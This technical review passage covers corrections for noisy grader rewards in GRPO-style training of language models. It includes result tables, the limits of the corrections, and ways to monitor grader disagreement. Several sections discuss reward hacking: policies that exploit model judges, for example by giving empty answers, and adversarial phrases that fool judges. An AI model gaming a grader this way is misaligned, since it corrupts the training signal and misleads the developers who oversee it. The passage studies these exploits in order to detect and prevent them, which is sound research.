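Suppose the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, so J is 0.7. An accepted answer gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. Correct answers get an average reward of 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and wrong ones get an average of 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14, which is 0. Individual rewards are as unreliable as before, and dividing by a small J makes them vary more.

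The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies each rollout's score (the direction that makes the rollout more likely) by a weight:

$$w = \begin{cases}\rho^- & \text{if the grader accepts,}\\ \rho^- - 1 & \text{if it rejects.}\end{cases}$$

In the same example, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for a correct answer and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for a wrong one. On average, the update therefore gives correct answers no weight and makes wrong answers less likely. Because probabilities add up to one, the total probability of correct answers rises by the same amount, and the average update is J times the update that a perfect grader would give.

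Neither correction changes the advantages in ordinary GRPO. Each corrected reward is the original reward multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, since $\hat{r} = \tilde{r}/J - \rho^+/J$ and $w = \tilde{r} - (1-\rho^-)$. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the shift, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the multiplier. If the grader accepts two of eight rollouts, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the rewards are the original 1 and 0 or the corrected 1.29 and −0.14.

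The paper avoids this by skipping the usual normalisation. The backward version subtracts the average of the other rollouts' corrected rewards and divides by a fixed or slowly changing scale. The forward version uses the weights directly, without subtracting a group average.

That makes the results harder to interpret. When errors are random, the uncorrected update already has the right direction on average, so the corrections can't help by fixing it. Any benefit could come from how the forward weights change learning from groups whose rollouts all get the same grade. If the grader rejects all eight rollouts, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, but the forward correction gives each −0.8 and makes all of them less likely.

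A test with wrong estimates of the false-negative rate fits this explanation. The true rate was 20%, and the researchers gave the forward correction estimates from 10% to 30%. Final accuracy hardly changed. The backward correction was more sensitive and did worse when the estimates were too high. The researchers present the forward correction's stability as robustness, which is useful in practice, but the result also suggests that the exact error rate matters little to this method. Training with the same fixed weights on error-free rewards would show how much of the benefit comes from dropping the normalisation.

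El Mansouri and colleagues apply the backward formula to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the correction amounts to dividing every advantage by J. In most training programs, the optimiser rescales its own steps, so the main lasting effect is to weaken the drift penalty relative to the reward.

For GRPO itself, they also replace the standard deviation of the observed rewards with an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, which they get by subtracting the variance that grading errors add. This estimate is unreliable in small groups. Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and 70% of correct ones, and it accepts one of eight rollouts. Even eight wrong answers would produce 1.6 acceptances on average, so the estimated variance is negative, about −0.11. The program must then substitute a small positive number, and the size of the update depends on which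 number the developer picked.

### What the corrections achieved

El Mansouri and colleagues found that the correction raised accuracy in every Dr. GRPO run with injected random errors.

| Policy and test | Wrong accepted / correct rejected | No errors | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 74.3 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40% / 50% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
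| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10% / 20% | 65.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.2 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30% / 40% | 52.8 | 52.6 | 53.0 |

For the Qwen models in the table, the correction recovered between a quarter and just over a third of the loss. Llama-3.2-1B scored 5 points higher with corrected errors than with no errors. The researchers suggest the correction also acts as regularisation. But corrected verdicts can't contain more information than the true rewards, so the gain must come from some other change to training. The weaker drift penalty is an obvious candidate, and an error-free run with an equally weak penalty would test it.

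They also trained with two real reward models, whose scores they turned into accept-or-reject verdicts. With Dr. GRPO, the correction added 2.3 points for Qwen3-0.6B with either reward model. For Llama-3.2-1B, it added 4.5 points with one and 6.7 with the other.

In the same paper, the researchers also ran GRPO with the corrected rewards but kept the usual division by the standard deviation. By their own algebra, the correction then leaves every advantage unchanged. Yet accuracy was 3.7 points lower than without the correction for one reward model and 0.8 points higher for the other. This probably means that two equivalent runs can finish almost 4 points apart by chance, though the researchers take the drop as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary. The full correction's gains over plain GRPO, 2.7 and 2.8 points, are smaller than that drop.

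*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* also tested errors that depended on the response's format. The grader accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but it rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in risky ones, such as decimals or answers without a box. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3 on six benchmarks before training and 17.6 after training on the uncorrected verdicts. It reached 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one, both close to the 31.6 it reached when trained on the rule checker's verdicts with no injected errors.

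It is encouraging that these corrections worked even though they used constant rates that were wrong for every individual format. But J was at least 0.35 for both kinds of format, and the theory of random errors predicts slow progress in that case rather than a decline, so something else was going wrong in the uncorrected run. Outside mathematics, training Llama-3.2-3B on uncorrected noisy rewards also cut its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 73.9% to 43.9%, while both corrected versions stayed near 74%. The corrections may be preventing unstable training as well as compensating for errors.

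The gains were smaller with real errors. In the runs below, the rule checker set the reward, and TinyV re-examined a random tenth of the checker's rejections. The last column shows runs that also used the forward correction, with the false-negative rate estimated from those re-examined rejections.

| Policy | Rules | Rules and appeals | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
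| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points for all four policies. When each policy had eight attempts at a problem, the correction beat the rules for only two of the four.

Appeals alone lowered the average for three policies, although TinyV's original results would suggest a gain. This may be partly because appeals changed few rewards. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 8.1% of rollouts went to appeal and TinyV overturned 22.9% of those, so it supplied only about one reward in eleven. If nearly all of those rewards had been correct, the policy should have improved slightly. Either TinyV accepted many wrong answers, or differences of one or two points are mostly chance, in which case the forward correction's gains may be chance too.

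### Errors that the corrections can't handle

Both corrections assume that errors are random. When half of the reference answers were the policy's own mistakes, the forward correction failed even when given the true error rates. Zhu and Kang found a similar result with natural human errors in BIRD, the database-query dataset. Models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the repaired data, and GPT-OSS-120B did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

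According to Gupta and Joshi, neither method has been tested against an exploitable false positive, and the formulas give no reason to expect either to handle one well. The forward correction doesn't estimate false positives. The backward correction multiplies the reward gap between accepted and rejected answers by 1/J. If a trick spreads and J falls from 0.7 to 0.35, a program that keeps its estimate of J current will double that gap, which benefits the trick along with everything else the grader accepts.

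The rates may also be wrong for the policy's answers. El Mansouri and colleagues made wrong answers by changing the numbers in correct ones, and AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of them. At about the same recall, it accepted 18.1% of the wrong answers among real responses to HardVerify-Math, though those problems were also harder.

### Watching the disagreement during training

Since exploits are the main danger, a developer who trains with a model grader needs to notice them early. In a hybrid, the answers that only the model accepts are the rule-based checker's rejections that the model overturns, so the program can plot their share at every step without extra grading. When Huang and colleagues' policy began to give empty answers, the jump in reward must have come from such overturned rejections, because Math-Verify does not accept an empty answer.

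A rising share could mean either that the rules are failing or that the policy is exploiting the model, but adjudicating a few of the disputed answers usually shows which. In the earlier example, where the gap between the graders widened to 20 points, a random sample of 20 answers that only the model accepted would include about 18 correct ones if the rules were failing and about 7 if the policy were exploiting the model.

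Sampling from the disagreement set also catches an exploit sooner. Suppose a new trick appears in 10 of 1,000 rollouts, alongside the usual 80 answers that only the generative grader accepts. A sample of 20 from those 90 answers will include at least one example of the trick about 90% of the time, compared with 18% for a sample of 20 from the whole batch. This works only if the rule-based checker rejects the trick, because answers that both graders accept don't enter the disagreement set or change the disagreement plot.

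Once people have found a trick that fools the grader, they can use it to retrain the grader. Gupta and Joshi report in *AdvJudge-Zero* that fine-tuning a model judge on phrases that had fooled it cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that the original judge had caused. A new search still found phrases that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so monitoring is still needed after one round of retraining.

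### Measuring and reporting the error rates

Gupta and Joshi propose that studies report how often the grader errs in each direction, or J with a margin of error, measured on answers from the policy itself both early and late in the run. This takes far more adjudication than spotting an exploit. To estimate a 5% false-positive rate to within two percentage points at the 95% confidence level, the number of wrong answers needed is

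$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456.$$

Only wrong answers count towards this total. In the batch of 1,000, where 55% of answers are wrong, an adjudicator would have to check about 830 randomly chosen rollouts to find enough of them. If the policy were right 90% of the time, the adjudicator would have to check about 4,600. The rollouts should come from different problems, since failures cluster by problem. Measuring a 5% false-negative rate takes the same number of correct answers.

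Adjudicating only the answers on which the graders disagree reduces the work needed to estimate the model's false-positive rate. If the graders are right whenever they agree, all of the model's false positives are among the answers that only it accepts. These are 8% of the batch and 37.5% of them are wrong, so the false-positive rate is 0.08 × 0.375/0.551, or 5.4%. An error of ten percentage points in the 37.5% changes the rate by only about 1.5 points, so adjudicating 48 of these answers is enough to estimate the rate to within two points.

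The assumption about agreement also needs checking, which removes much of the saving in adjudications. If an adjudicator solves 300 of the problems on which both graders accepted the answer and finds no mistakes, up to 1% of such answers could still be wrong, which would add 0.7 points to the false-positive rate. This check brings the total to about 350 adjudications, still less than half the number that random sampling needs.

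If two measured rates each have a margin of error of two percentage points, the difference between them has a margin of about 2.8 points. Reporting the rates from the start and end of training would therefore reveal a rise from 5% to 35%, but would not reliably reveal one from 5% to 7%.

Much of the rest of the protocol addresses problems that have made published results hard to compare. Researchers following it report the grader's version and extraction settings, how often it returns no valid verdict, and how it responds to adversarial answers. They also report an oracle reward beside the training reward, results from the final checkpoint as well as the best one, results from several seeds, and comparisons with random and format-only rewards on more than one family of models. They name the evaluation grader separately and release the verdicts. If they release both graders' verdicts on the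 same rollouts, readers can rebuild the table of agreements and disagreements and adjudicate a sample themselves.
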